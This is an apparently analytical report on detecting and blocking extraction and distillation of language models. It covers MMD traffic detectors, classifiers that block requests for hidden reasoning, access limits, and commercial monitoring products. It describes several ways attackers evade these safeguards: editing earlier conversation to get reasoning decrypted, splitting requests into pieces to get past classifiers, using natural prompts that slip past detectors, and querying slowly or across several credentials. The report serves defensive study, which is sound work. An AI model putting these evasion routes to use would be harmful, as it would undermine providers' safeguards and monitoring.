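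The probable cause, inferred from these figures, is that the threshold comes from single comparisons while the live score is an average of 20. For large benign batches, about a quarter of the variance of a single comparison comes from the new window, a quarter from the reference batch and half from the comparison between them. Averaging over 20 independent reference batches leaves the new window's share unchanged and divides the rest by 20. The variance therefore falls to 0.25 + 0.75/20, or 29%, of its value for a single comparison, and the standard deviation falls to 54%.

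If the scores roughly follow a bell curve, the 95th percentile of single comparisons is 1.64 standard deviations above the mean. Averaged scores vary less, so the same threshold is about 3.1 of their standard deviations above the mean, and benign windows would exceed it about 0.1% of the time. The same calculation gives about 0.5% for 5 reference batches. Both figures are close to the measured rates, given how few false alarms there were.

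A provider that wants to control its false positive rate should therefore average the calibration scores in the same way as the live ones. This would lower the threshold, so the detector would catch more of the diluted attacks. In a test on five of the pairs, lowering the threshold from the 95th to the 90th percentile raised detection at a 5% share from 74.4% to 83.6%, and raised the false positive rate from zero to 1.6%.

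The low rate is also less certain than the number of benign windows suggests. The 50 windows of 1,500 queries each hold 75,000 in total, all from a fifth of one benign collection. Unless that collection had at least 375,000 queries, some windows shared queries, so the 50 windows were not independent trials.

### Small attack shares and large windows

Detection drops quickly at low attack shares because the MMD² score depends on the square of the share. If attack queries make up a share ρ of a window, they shift the window's average by ρ times the difference between attack and benign traffic, and MMD² squares that shift. If pure attack traffic scores 0.1, a window with a 10% share scores about 0.001 and one with a 5% share about 0.00025. With the threshold at 0.0004, the detector would usually catch the first window and miss the second.

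A larger window helps because chance differences between benign batches shrink roughly in inverse proportion to window size. With 6,000 queries instead of 1,500, the threshold in this example would fall to about 0.0001, low enough to catch the 5% attack. Detecting an attacker with half the share of queries thus requires a window four times as large.

The detector caught far more attacks with larger windows when attack queries made up a small share of traffic. On the same five pairs, Liu and colleagues found that it caught 1.2% of attacks at a 5% share and 4.8% at a 10% share with windows of 100 queries, compared with 74.4% and 93.6% with windows of 1,500. The false positive rate stayed between 0% and 1.2% throughout. At shares of 25% or more, the detector caught nearly all attacks even with the smallest windows.

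In the earlier example of a service with 100 million requests a day, a single attacker sent about 0.5% of them. By the rule above, the detector would need a window of about 600,000 queries to perform as well as it does at a 10% share. Such a service receives that many in under nine minutes. But a detector that sensitive would also flag harmless changes of the same size, such as one large new customer or a school holiday.

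Linking accounts first is more promising, because the MMD signal is 400 times stronger in a group of accounts where the attacker's share is 10% instead of 0.5%.

The choice of encoder made less difference. Across five encoders, the average TPR over all attack shares ranged from 89.8% to 94.1% and the FPR from 0.3% to 1.7%. Detection at a 5% attack share varied more, from 52.0% to 72.1%, so a provider worried about diluted attacks has reason to try several encoders on its own traffic.

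Computing time is manageable at this window size. The default version took 396 seconds to process 300 windows from one pair, or about 1.3 seconds each. Using 5 reference batches and 250 calibration comparisons reduced the total to 351 seconds.

### Which attacks were hard to detect

At a 5% share, the TPR averaged 59.0% but ranged from 4% to 100%. The clearest pattern appears in eight of the pairs, which come from a method for copying text classifiers and question-answering models. The attacker sends either strings of random words or real sentences from Wikipedia. The next table shows how often MMD detected each version at a 5% share.

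| Benign traffic | Random words | Wikipedia sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences from film reviews (SST-2) | 88.0% | 52.7% |
| Pairs of sentences to compare (MNLI) | 65.3% | 11.3% |
| Reading-comprehension questions (SQuAD) | 86.0% | 4.0% |
| Yes-or-no questions (BoolQ) | 90.7% | 4.0% |

SQuAD and BoolQ are built around Wikipedia passages, so Wikipedia sentences are especially hard to distinguish from normal queries there. Even at a 10% share, MMD caught only 60.7% of these attacks on SQuAD and 51.3% on BoolQ, while it caught at least 99.3% of every other attack in the study. DATE caught more of them, 68.7% on SQuAD and 100% on BoolQ, but it also flagged 8.7% and 14.7% of the benign windows.

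Liu and colleagues say that attacks are easier to detect when they use templates or concentrate on one domain. Their results support this for the template attack, Model Leeching, which MMD detected every time at every share. The medical questions are a doubtful example, since MMD detected only 46.7% of those windows at a 5% share, below the average for all attacks.

The detector succeeded against Model Leeching, but it only had to detect a template. The attack wraps SQuAD questions in one, and the benign traffic consists of SQuAD questions without one. An honest company that wrapped its questions in its own template might look just as unusual.

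### When the attacker uses real people's prompts

*Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, October 2026) tested the MMD detector on more natural queries. The benchmark ran MMD, PRADA and SEAT against two attacks with a budget of 1,000 queries each. Two of its authors also designed MMD, so they had little reason to make it look bad.

The first attack, QEDKS, also generated the medical questions in the earlier study. It starts with three questions and expands them into 498 queries from templates and 499 follow-ups to the model's answers. The second, SeqKD, takes queries from a fixed pool, 80% of which are prompts that people sent to chatbots. The rest come from public collections of mathematics, science and general-knowledge questions.

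| Detector | QEDKS windows flagged | SeqKD windows flagged | Benign windows flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMD | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| SEAT | 100% | 5% | 0% |
| PRADA | 0% | 5% | 25% |

MMD detected every QEDKS window and no SeqKD windows, even though all of them were pure attack traffic. It probably missed the SeqKD windows because prompts written by real people don't differ enough from benign traffic for a comparison of embeddings to work. The small window size of 50 queries is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because MMD caught nearly all pure attack windows of 100 queries in the earlier study.

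The false positive rates in this test are very uncertain because Liu, Zhao and colleagues had only four benign windows left after calibration. PRADA's 25% is one false alarm, and even MMD's zero is compatible with a true rate as high as 53%.

An attacker may not lose much by choosing natural prompts. In the benchmark's main comparison of attacks, surrogates trained with SeqKD averaged 61.1% on six tests of ability, and those trained with QEDKS averaged 59.1%. With another pair of models, SeqKD averaged 57.6% and QEDKS 63.3%. SeqKD's accuracy hardly changed between 100 and 10,000 queries, so these experiments don't show which method would work better in an attack using millions of queries.

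The SeqKD result suggests that an MMD test would also miss the customer requests that Moonshot and DeepSeek relayed to Claude. The test would be more likely to detect Alibaba's fixed prompt, provided the encoder processed that part of each request.

### CAP and other detectors for text

*Stealing and Defending the Ends of LLMs* (Kulkarni, Boenisch and Dziedzic, 2026) describes CAP, which protects language models that a provider has adapted to particular tasks. CAP estimates how much of the embedding space a client's queries have covered and uses this estimate when it distorts the model's answers.

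According to Liu, Guo and Dong, CAP's designers reported that the distortion reduced the accuracy of stolen copies from 86.0–93.6% to 50.9–52.9%, while legitimate users still got 78.5–88.2%. Both ends of that last range are lower than those for copies stolen without the distortion, which suggests that legitimate users lost some accuracy too.

CAP's coverage score performs much worse when used only as an alarm, without the distortion. The original version flagged 21.4% of attackers and 1.9% of benign users. The adapted version in the results table caught more attacks but had the highest false positive rate of the seven methods. The test is somewhat unfair because CAP can respond gradually as the score rises, while an alarm either goes off or doesn't.

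The CAP experiment counts against wide coverage as a sign of extraction in text. When Liu, Guo and Dong raised an alarm only for unusually wide coverage, CAP detected 28.6% of pure attack windows, the rate they would get by catching every window in four of the 14 pairs and none in the other ten. When they also raised an alarm for unusually narrow coverage, CAP detected all the pure attack windows. In most of the pairs, then, the extraction queries apparently had narrower coverage than benign traffic.

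DATE, a neural network trained on benign text to recognise words that don't belong, showed a similar effect. Its score rises when text seems unusual. An alarm for high scores alone caught 64.3% of pure attack windows, while an alarm for both high and low scores caught 98.0%, so some extraction traffic looked more regular than normal customer traffic. Pseudo-class energy, which groups benign queries into clusters and scores new ones by their distance from the cluster centres, missed every pure attack window in three pairs.

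Few other detectors are designed for text. *JudgeStealer* (2026), a paper on copying a language model's ability to grade answers, notes that dedicated query detection for language models is still limited and that most ideas come from defences for older kinds of model.

### What public datasets leave out

The benign windows in Liu, Guo and Dong's study are random samples of queries from many people. A real account belongs to one customer, who may ask only about tax law. MMD would correctly show that this customer's window differs from general traffic, as it did for the window at 1, 1, 1 and 1 in the earlier example. The 0.3% false positive rate therefore applies best to windows that mix many customers. The rate could be far higher for single accounts or linked groups. The study contains no benign windows from either.

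A provider could fix part of this by comparing the past traffic of individual benign customers with the general reference and setting the threshold from those scores. This would raise the threshold, perhaps a lot, and make attackers with narrow interests harder to tell from specialists.

The benign text also has little in common with what people send to a general-purpose model. In 12 of the 14 pairs, the target does a single task, such as deciding whether a film review is positive, and the benign queries are the standard test material for that task. Wikipedia sentences are out of place among film reviews, but a general chatbot may routinely receive them from people who want them summarised or translated. Only the medical pair uses real chatbot conversations, and the researchers kept only those related to medicine.

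Requests from coding agents can each contain long instructions, several files and the whole conversation so far, but small encoders like those used in these studies process only the first few hundred tokens. For many such requests, the embedding would represent the coding tool's standard instructions and leave out what the user asked. The provider would have to decide which part of each request to embed, and this choice could change the results considerably.

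Liu, Guo and Dong acknowledge that they did not cover every language or test multi-turn conversations, tool use or production traffic. Their detector also ignores timestamps and account details, which a provider would have. *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (2026) addresses part of the gap by extending the MMD approach to whole populations of real users in which as few as 0.5% of accounts are colluding.

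## Classifiers that block requests for a model's hidden reasoning

A prompt meant to make a language model reveal its protected reasoning can look suspicious on its own, unlike most extraction prompts, because few customers need that reasoning. A provider can try to recognise such requests and withhold the answer. In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both described systems that do this.

### What hidden reasoning is worth to a copier

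A model's protected reasoning, or chain of thought, may include splitting a problem into parts, trying a method, finding a mistake and starting again. Customers usually see only the final answer, sometimes with a summary of the steps. OpenAI points out that the full reasoning can contain information the answer leaves out.

Suppose a customer asks how many positive whole numbers below 1,000 are divisible by 3 or 5. A student model trained only on the answer, 466, learns very little that would help with the next question. The reasoning would show how to add the 333 multiples of 3 to the 199 multiples of 5, then subtract 66 for the numbers that are multiples of both, a method that works for any similar question. The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* quotes Anthropic as calling transcripts of Claude's reasoning the most valuable kind of data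 for distillers.

How much protection hiding the reasoning gives depends on the skill being copied. *DistillGuard* (Jiang, 2026) found that removing the reasoning reduced performance in mathematics to 31.4%, from a baseline of 67.8%, but had no effect on code generation. Perhaps this is because a finished program shows most of how the problem was solved, while a numerical answer such as 466 shows none of the steps.

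### OpenAI's study of students with and without exact reasoning

OpenAI tested how much its own models' hidden reasoning would improve a copy. It trained two versions of the same pretrained student model on a teacher model's work in programming and defensive cybersecurity, according to OKDIARIO's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026). One version learned from the final responses, reasoning summaries and tool interactions that users normally see, while the other had access to the exact reasoning.

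OpenAI chose harmless tasks to find out whether the skills learned from them carry over to attacks. Finding a software flaw so that its owner can fix it takes much the same skill as finding one to attack. If those skills carry over, refusing dangerous requests won't stop someone copying the model from acquiring dangerous abilities.

After supervised fine-tuning, in which a student learns to imitate the teacher's examples, the student with the exact reasoning usually did better on cybersecurity tests. OpenAI then trained both students further with reinforcement learning, after which the student with the exact reasoning led only at the highest level of computation tested per answer. OKDIARIO reported that the other student did better with less computation. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks* mentions the advantage at high computation but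 leaves out the reversal. The reversal may occur because a student trained on long reasoning learns to reason at length and does worse when it has to stop early.

OpenAI concluded that protecting the reasoning may limit the transfer of cyberattack skills. The results support this for someone copying the model who stops after fine-tuning or can use a lot of computation, but support it less for others. The study covered one field and one initial student model, and OpenAI has a commercial interest in the conclusion. The study also didn't train a student on final answers alone, so it doesn't show how much the summaries added.

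### How a request classifier works

A request classifier scores a single exchange. The provider can run it on the request before the model starts, on the reply as the model writes it, or on both, and block the exchange if the score is too high. By default, the MMD detector collects 1,500 queries before it produces a score, and by then the provider has already answered them.

OpenAI uses classifiers on both requests and replies, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 公布反蒸馏防护进展*. Checking the reply helps when the wording of a request hides its purpose. The provider also has the original reasoning, so it could search the reply for long passages copied from it. That search would miss a paraphrase or translation, which is one reason to train a classifier as well.

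Many services show a reply while the model is still writing it, and the provider can't take back words that have reached the customer. Tom's Hardware reported that after the July campaign against its models, OpenAI added checks that hold streamed output if it might expose reasoning. Holding back 200 tokens from a model that writes 100 a second delays the reply by two seconds, so a provider would want to hold only the replies that look suspicious.

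A request classifier needs labelled examples of both extraction attempts and benign requests, whereas MMD needs only benign traffic for calibration. Past campaigns supply some of the attempts. For instance, the attacker who tried over 12,000 techniques on Claude left Anthropic with a large collection. People hired to attack the system can supply more.

Benign examples are harder to choose. A pupil may ask to see the working for a sum, a developer may ask why a coding agent deleted a file, and a company may want reasons for a grade, but distillers make similar requests. The model may write a new explanation but must not reveal its hidden reasoning, and the labels have to reflect that distinction.

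A provider can also generate training examples. Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* describes safeguards against requests for help with weapons. Anthropic wrote rules for what the model may and may not do, then trained the classifiers on synthetic examples based on those rules. In later tests, attackers got past the classifiers by breaking a forbidden request into harmless-looking pieces or having the model disguise its reply. Anthropic then built a classifier that reads the request and reply together. It more than halved the number of successful attacks but increased computation by 50%.

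### Why two stages cost less

A provider can screen all traffic with a classifier that uses little compute and send only the suspicious exchanges to a more compute-intensive one for a closer check.

Suppose a provider receives a million requests, of which 1,000 try to extract hidden reasoning. The screen uses one unit of computation per request, and the closer check uses 50. The screen sends 95% of the extraction attempts and 2% of the benign requests to the closer check, which blocks 98% of those attempts and 2% of those benign requests.

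| | Extraction attempts | Benign requests |
|---|---|---|
| Received | 1,000 | 999,000 |
| Sent on by the screen | 950 | 19,980 |
| Blocked after the closer check | 931 | 400 |

The screen uses a million units of computation and the 20,930 closer checks use 1,046,500, for a total of about 2 million. Running the closer check on every request would take 50 million. The final false positive rate is 400 out of 999,000, or 0.04%. It would have been 2% if the provider had blocked everything the screen flagged. That rate is acceptable for the screen because each mistake adds only some computation and a short delay, and the provider never refuses a request because of the screen alone.

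The 50 attempts that the screen misses never reach the closer check. The provider can catch more of them by making the screen more sensitive. If it sent on 99% of attempts and 5% of benign requests, the system would block 97% of attempts instead of 93%. It would use about 3.5 million units, only 7% of what it would use to check every request closely.

The low false positive rate also depends on the two stages misclassifying different benign requests. If both tended to misclassify the same ones, the closer check might block 30% of the benign requests that reached it, and the final false positive rate would be 0.6%.

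In Anthropic's weapons safeguards, the screen is a probe that reads the model's internal activations. These are numbers the model already calculates while processing a request, so reading them takes almost no extra computation. Anthropic found that the probe and a separate classifier caught different things, and it uses both for the closer check. The earlier version added 23.7% to computing costs, while the new one adds about 1%. In a month of traffic on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the new version refused 0.05% of harmless queries. These figures show what a two-stage design can achieve, but they come from the weapons safeguards and don't measure how well Anthropic's distillation classifier works.

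### Anthropic's safeguards of October 2026

On October 12, Anthropic announced a two-stage classifier that detects attempts to extract Claude's reasoning, along with limits on where that reasoning can go and penalties for repeat offenders.

The limits concern the encrypted block of reasoning that a customer's program returns with each request. Despite the encryption, someone could get Claude to decrypt and print the reasoning by editing the part of the conversation that came before the block. According to Anthropic's developer help page *Preserved thinking*, the API now checks that a block returns with the same instructions, tools and messages that produced it. If they don't match, the developer gets an error or can choose to have Claude answer without the block. A provider could build such a check by putting a hash of the earlier conversation inside the block and recalculating it when the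 block comes back.

In October, the rule covered Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5 only for API accounts created since August 31, according to KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques*. Anthropic started with new accounts because distillation-related abuse was most concentrated among them. Older accounts remained exempt on those models, which may have made these accounts more attractive to thieves and resellers. The rule covers every API account on the later Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2.

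Anthropic also stopped older models with weaker safeguards from reading the reasoning of recent ones, a method researchers had used in their tests in July. On Claude Sonnet 5.5 and several other models, only the account that created a reasoning block, or a linked account, can use the reasoning inside. A distiller who loses an account therefore can't simply open a new one and continue from saved transcripts. The check also protects customers, because reasoning can contain private information and people sometimes share or leak transcripts.

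These limits follow fixed rules, so they don't depend on a classifier's prediction of what a customer wants. They can still disrupt honest work. Developers may have to rewrite programs that shorten old messages to save space, insert reminders or change the available tools halfway through a conversation. Dropping the blocks avoids the error but can make Claude write many more tokens, so Anthropic recommends it only as a temporary measure.

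The classifier looks for direct and indirect attempts to obtain the model's full reasoning. Internal and external teams tried to get around it, and Anthropic fixed the weaknesses they found, KultureGeek reported. Anthropic said the system was about as robust as its safeguards against helping to build bioweapons and had a false positive rate below 0.1%, according to The Straits Times.

The meaning of that rate depends on which benign requests Anthropic counted. Most customers never mention the model's reasoning, so a classifier could easily avoid blocking their requests. Suppose one benign request in 1,000 discusses the reasoning and the classifier blocks half of those. The false positive rate over all benign requests would be only 0.05%, but developers who study or debug reasoning would find the service very hard to use. A separate rate for benign requests that look like extraction would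 be more informative.

Anthropic also claims that distillers now extract 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens than before. The company measured this on its own platform, and no outsider has audited it. Anthropic can only count tokens from extraction it detects, so the figure would also fall if attackers switched to a method it can't detect. Anthropic admits it doesn't know how long the defences will withstand new techniques, according to Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs*.

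### OpenAI's results of November 2026

OpenAI published its figures on November 20, three days after presenting GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. In an internal test, automated attackers based on six models tried to recover protected reasoning and adapted their attacks to the responses they got.

Attacks that sought the model's reasoning from an earlier prompt had an average success rate of 54.0% against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra with the updated ones. For attacks that sought reasoning from the request in progress, the success rate fell from 22.9% to 0.9%.

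OpenAI had changed several things between the two models. It trained GPT-6.2 Astra to recognise and refuse extraction requests, used classifiers on requests and replies, and restricted the reuse of reasoning across conversations, models and organisations. IT之家 reported that if someone edits an earlier message, the API discards the reasoning that came after it. Older models with weaker safeguards can't read the new models' reasoning.

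One attacker may have done much better than the average success rate of 0.2%. If all six attacking models made the same number of attempts and five always failed, the sixth succeeded 1.2% of the time. A real attacker could look for the technique that worked and repeat it. The result also covers only attacks that the models devised, and people might think of others. The attacking models had no inside access to the models they attacked, which is realistic for an outside customer.

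The test's results may not apply to every way of reaching OpenAI's models. According to Tom's Hardware, OpenAI said in September that it still had to give versions hosted by its partners the same protections as its own products, and add more checks for attacks that use the output of tools. Attackers will look for the least protected route, so a success rate measured on one route is weak evidence of the rate on another.

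### Why the two results can't be compared

| | Anthropic, October | OpenAI, November |
|---|---|---|
| What the figure counts | Reasoning tokens that distillers extracted | Share of attacks that recovered reasoning |
| Who measured it | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| Source of the attacks | Distillers on Anthropic's platform | Six attacker models in an internal test |
| Reported change | 90% to 99% fewer tokens | 54.0% to 0.2% for an earlier prompt; 22.9% to 0.9% for the current request |
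| Defences included | Access limits, classifier, action against accounts | Model training, classifiers, access limits |

Anthropic's figure depends on how many attempts attackers make as well as how often they succeed. Suppose attackers make 1,000 attempts and 540 succeed, a rate of 54%. If the success rate falls to 0.2% but attackers respond with 100,000 attempts, 200 succeed. The success rate has fallen by 99.6%, but the number of successes has fallen by only 63%. Conversely, if attackers lose interest and make a tenth as many attempts, the amount extracted falls by 90% even if the safeguards are no better.

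So the figures don't show which company protects its reasoning better. To compare them, an independent group would have to run the same attacks on both companies' models, with the same number of attempts and the same definition of success. That definition would have to cover partial successes, because a few recovered sentences are much less useful to someone copying the model than a complete transcript.

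### Separating the classifier from the access limits

Anthropic's result combines the effects of all its measures. Suppose distillers used to extract 100 million reasoning tokens a day and now extract 5 million. The access limits might have stopped 80% of the extraction and the classifier 75% of the rest, or the limits might have stopped 50% and the classifier 90% of the rest. Both combinations give the same 95% fall, but the classifier is much more effective in the second.

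To separate the classifier's effect from that of the access limits, a provider could run the classifier on requests the limits have already stopped and record which ones it would also have blocked. Comparing new and old accounts on the same model is less reliable, because the rule on edited conversations applied only to new accounts, which already had a higher concentration of abuse before the rule began.

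OpenAI's two tests partly show how much each safeguard contributes in its own system. An attack on the current request doesn't need to move reasoning from an earlier conversation, so limits on reuse probably contributed little to the fall from 22.9% to 0.9%. Most of that fall probably came from the classifiers and the changes to the model, but the test doesn't separate the two. For attacks on earlier reasoning, the access limits could account for much of the fall from 54.0% to 0.2%. Testing GPT-6.2 Astra with each safeguard switched off in turn would measure their separate effects.

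Even with perfect access limits, a provider would have reason to keep the classifier, because someone who never edits a conversation or changes accounts can still ask the model to reveal its current reasoning. The access limits can stop a cleverly worded attack that the classifier misses, if the attack depends on moving old reasoning.

### Copying from ordinary answers

None of these safeguards stops a customer from saving ordinary answers and training a model on them. The Frontier Model Forum describes another method that also doesn't require hidden reasoning, in which the copier trains a third model to tell the teacher's answers from the student's, then trains the student until the third model can no longer tell them apart.

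Code is probably the clearest gap. Distillers in several of the reported campaigns wanted coding skills, and Jiang found that removing the reasoning did nothing to protect them. Jiang concluded that current defences that change a model's output are not enough to prevent copying in general. Mathematics is easier to protect, but customers want worked solutions, which may contain many of the same steps as the hidden reasoning.

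If Anthropic's safeguards led distillers to collect ordinary answers instead of hidden reasoning, its count of extracted reasoning tokens would fall even though the copying continued. A request to fix a bug should pass the classifier, whoever sends it. A provider still has to link accounts and examine their traffic together to find out whether thousands of such requests come from one distiller.

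## Choosing among commercial detection products

Many vendors sell tools that monitor traffic to AI models, but few document an alert for model extraction. The tools are mostly meant for companies that use AI and worry about outsiders manipulating a model, running up the bill or stealing keys. A company that sells access to its own model also has to watch its paying customers.

A product's position in the system determines which users' requests it can tell apart. Suppose customers send requests to a company's application, which passes them to a model hosted in the cloud. A firewall in front of the application can record each customer's API key and network address. A monitoring tool in the cloud receives every request from the application, often under a single set of credentials, so it may treat hundreds of customers as one user.

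### Gateways and web firewalls

An API gateway checks customers' keys and enforces their quotas, while a web application firewall blocks requests that match known attacks. Vendors now sell versions of both that also read prompts.

Cloudflare's *AI Security for Apps is now generally available* (2026) describes a firewall service that went on general sale to enterprise customers in March. Cloudflare previously called it Firewall for AI, according to tpimenta.xyz's *Firewall for AI & LLMs*, an unofficial guide. The service checks each prompt for injection (text meant to override the model's instructions), personal data, and toxic or sensitive topics.

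Customers can also define their own topics, and the service scores how relevant each prompt is to them. A company could define a topic for requests to reveal the model's hidden reasoning, which might work as a rough version of the classifiers that Anthropic and OpenAI built. Its blocking rules could then combine that score with the sender's address and hundreds of other details. But the announcement doesn't describe any way to compare prompts with each other, so the service would probably miss extraction that uses ordinary questions. In August, Cloudflare still described the service as detecting injection, personal data and unsafe topics.

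Akamai's *Protect your AI apps*, the documentation for its Firewall for AI, lists "Data Exfiltration & Model Theft" among the threats that older firewalls can't handle. The launch announcement, in KBI.Media's *Akamai Firewall for AI Enables Secure AI Applications with Advanced Threat Protection*, promised protection against large-scale data scraping. According to Akamai, the firewall inspects users' prompts and the model's outputs. A buyer would have to ask whether it also compares one customer's prompts over days or weeks.

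The way a company connects the firewall also affects which traffic gets blocked. Zuplo's *Akamai AI Firewall* explains how to send prompts and replies from Zuplo's API gateway to Akamai. The gateway enforces only rules set to deny, so a rule set to alert lets the request through. The company also has to choose whether the gateway blocks or allows traffic that the firewall fails to inspect.

Some gateway products rely on request volume. Traceable's *AI Firewall Policies* describes one rule for unusually many AI requests within a set period and another for prompts designed to use up tokens. Traceable presents the first as protection against automation abuse, misuse and denial of service. That rule could catch a careless extractor, but many of the accounts in the reported campaigns sent too few requests a day to stand out.

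### Bot management

Bot-management products try to distinguish people from software. DataDome claims in *Bot protection that stops bad bots and malicious AI agents* that its product separates human users, legitimate AI agents and malicious bots on websites, mobile apps and APIs. Gupta's *Top 5 Bot Management & Anti-Fraud Bot Tools of 2026* (2026) compares DataDome with HUMAN, Kasada, Cloudflare and PerimeterX, which now belongs to HUMAN. DataDome, HUMAN and Kasada run JavaScript in the visitor's browser. Kasada's code makes the browser solve a puzzle that takes little computation for one visitor but a lot for someone opening thousands of sessions.

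Knowing that a program sent an API request is of little use to a model provider, because nearly all legitimate API clients are programs. Bot detection products are more useful on a sign-up page or a consumer chatbot, where they might expose software that opens accounts in bulk or a reseller that runs personal subscriptions through a program. DataDome advertises a false positive rate below 0.01%, but that is the company's own figure for detecting bots, not extraction.

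### Threat detection from cloud providers

Microsoft, Amazon and Google all sell threat detection for AI models that run in their clouds, and they publish descriptions of their alerts.

Microsoft's *Alerts for AI services* lists the AI alerts in Defender for Cloud, and none is for model extraction. The closest are two for "wallet attacks," in which someone sends excessive requests to cost the owner money. One detects many identical requests, but most extraction methods need varied ones. The other detects volumes that don't fit the resource's past usage. It could catch a very large extraction, although it compares usage across the whole resource, not for each customer.

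Microsoft also has a preview alert for reconnaissance, including attempts to "extract system instructions." These are the standing instructions a developer gives a model, and someone can obtain them without copying the model. Another alert covers changes in the network addresses, client programs or login methods used to reach a resource, which would help detect the use of stolen keys.

AWS's *GuardDuty AI Protection finding types* documents three alerts, all of low severity by default:

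- A set of credentials calls a model in an unusual way, for example from a new address or with a new client program.
- Its token volumes are far above normal and coincide with other unusual signals. AWS interprets this as a possible attempt to inflate costs.
- AWS's own prompt filter detects an injection attempt.

AWS keeps a baseline for each identity, meaning each set of AWS credentials. If an application uses the same credentials for all its customers, they share a baseline. The company running the application could assign separate credentials to each customer. AWS would then have a token baseline for every customer, but the network address and client program would still be the application's.

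GuardDuty AI Protection's alert for unusual calls can be very easy to trigger. Classmethod, a Japanese cloud consultancy, tried the service in July 2026 and set off that alert with several prompts meant to demonstrate the injection alert, as described in its post *GuardDuty AI Protection, which enables threat detection for AI-related services*. Classmethod called the service a preview in that post but reported in another that it had become generally available on July 14.

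Google Cloud's *AI Protection overview* says, in an example about a robotics manufacturer, that the product "detects attempts to exfiltrate trained models." But the alert categories it lists concern service accounts, permissions and suspicious programs running on servers that host AI agents. Google Cloud explains that one of them, "New AI API Method," flags unusual administrative activity, although the name could suggest that it covers customers' queries. The claim about trained models probably refers to someone copying the model's files from inside the company's cloud, which requires no queries.

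### AI runtime security products

AI runtime security products examine a model's inputs and outputs while the model is in use. HiddenLayer, which specialises in these products, makes the most direct claim about extraction. Its product brief in CrowdStrike's online store says its platform stops model extraction. An older HiddenLayer datasheet says the product combines supervised and unsupervised learning with behavioural and static analysis, but this description is too general to show whether the product tests a customer's queries as a group.

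HiddenLayer has described its product as monitoring the requests sent to a model and the model's predictions, which would give a vendor enough data to run PRADA or the MMD detector, for example. Detectors like ADD would be harder to offer because they need more data. SoftwareOne's reseller listing, *HiddenLayer AI Detection and Response (AIDR)*, describes the current product as blocking prompt injection, leaks of personal data and malicious behaviour by AI agents. A buyer should therefore check whether HiddenLayer's claim about extraction applies to language models or dates from when the company mainly protected classifiers.

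### Log analysis platforms

A log analysis platform collects records from many systems and searches them for suspicious patterns. Elastic publishes its search rules, so a buyer can see what triggers an alert.

Elastic's *AWS Bedrock High-Frequency Single-Model Inference API Probing* (2026) raises an alert when one AWS identity makes at least 500 successful calls to one model within a short period. Elastic wrote the rule to detect membership inference, in which an attacker tries to find out whether a particular record was in the training data, but extraction also produces many calls. Elastic acknowledges that attackers can avoid the rule by querying slowly or using several sets of credentials. It also warns that chat applications, evaluation pipelines and load tests will exceed any fixed threshold. An application that makes 500,000 calls a day makes 500 about every 86 seconds.

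The closest thing to an extraction alert is a November 2026 rule for Google's Vertex AI, listed on detection.fyi, an index of detection rules. It flags high numbers of requests and tokens for one model, and its description lists extraction, quota abuse, and a compromised caller as possible causes. The rule adds up usage for the whole model, not for each caller. Vertex's prompt logs don't record a stable caller identity, so an analyst would have to search separate audit logs to find out who sent the requests.

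The table compares the products as their vendors or resellers described them in 2025 and 2026, apart from HiddenLayer's older datasheet.

| Product | Category | Main inputs | Documented alerts or protection | Anything specific to extraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare AI Security for Apps | Web firewall | Prompts, web request details | Prompt attacks, personal data, chosen topics | None named |
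| Akamai Firewall for AI | Web firewall | Prompts and replies | Unauthorised queries, adversarial inputs, data scraping | Lists model theft as a threat |
| Traceable AI Firewall | API security | API requests, prompts | High volume, prompts that waste tokens, code in prompts | None named |
| DataDome Bot Protect | Bot management | Signals from browsers, apps and APIs | Malicious bots | None named |
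| Microsoft Defender for Cloud | Cloud threat detection | Prompts, replies, usage and access records | Usage anomalies, prompt attacks | None |
| AWS GuardDuty AI Protection | Cloud threat detection | AWS activity logs | Usage anomalies, prompt attacks | None |
| Google Cloud AI Protection | Cloud threat detection | Account activity, behaviour of hosted agents | Unusual access, permission changes, attacks on agents | Claims to detect theft of trained models |
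| HiddenLayer AIDR | AI runtime security | Requests and model outputs | Prompt attacks, data leaks, agent behaviour | Claims to stop extraction |
| Elastic | Log analysis | Logs from cloud and AI services | Usage anomalies, stolen credentials, prompt attacks | One volume rule names extraction as a possible cause |

No vendor in the table appears to have published a true positive or false positive rate for detecting extraction. The research detectors have many weaknesses, but other people could at least check their reported results. Buyers of commercial products have only the vendor's description until they run their own tests.

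### What MITRE and OWASP labels mean

Vendors often advertise that a product "maps to" a public list of attacks. HiddenLayer, for instance, claims to cover more than 64 tactics and techniques across MITRE ATLAS and OWASP's list for language models.

MITRE's ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, lists model extraction as AML.T0024.002, *Extract AI Model*. This entry is part of a broader one, AML.T0024, *Exfiltration via AI Inference API*, which also includes membership inference and model inversion (reconstructing private training data from a model's answers). A vendor could truthfully label a membership-inference detector AML.T0024 even if it had never tested the product on extraction. Elastic's Bedrock rule has labels for the broader entry and membership inference, but not for extraction.

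OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of common software risks, groups model extraction with attacks that overload a service or run up its costs. OWASP's *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption* explains that all of these attacks depend on a service allowing excessive, uncontrolled use. It lists extraction twice, as "Model Extraction via API," which produces a partial or shadow copy, and as "Functional Model Replication," its name for adversarial distillation.

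Grouping these attacks under LLM10 makes sense for prevention, because a quota makes all of them harder. OWASP also recommends restricting log-probabilities and token biases, the two API options used in the attack on the last layer of OpenAI's models. But a vendor can claim to address LLM10 with only a simple rate limit. Cloudflare said its firewall addressed several OWASP risks, including "unbound consumption," although there is no extraction detector in its documentation.

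A detection rule's name and description can also be misleading. The description of Elastic's *Potential Azure OpenAI Model Theft* (2025) mentions unauthorised API calls and unusually large data transfers, but the rule searches only for "ListKey" events, which occur when someone asks Azure for an account's secret keys. It raises an alert if it finds at least 100 of these events or if the longest response to one reaches a million units in the log. A customer who already has access could send ten million queries without creating a ListKey event.

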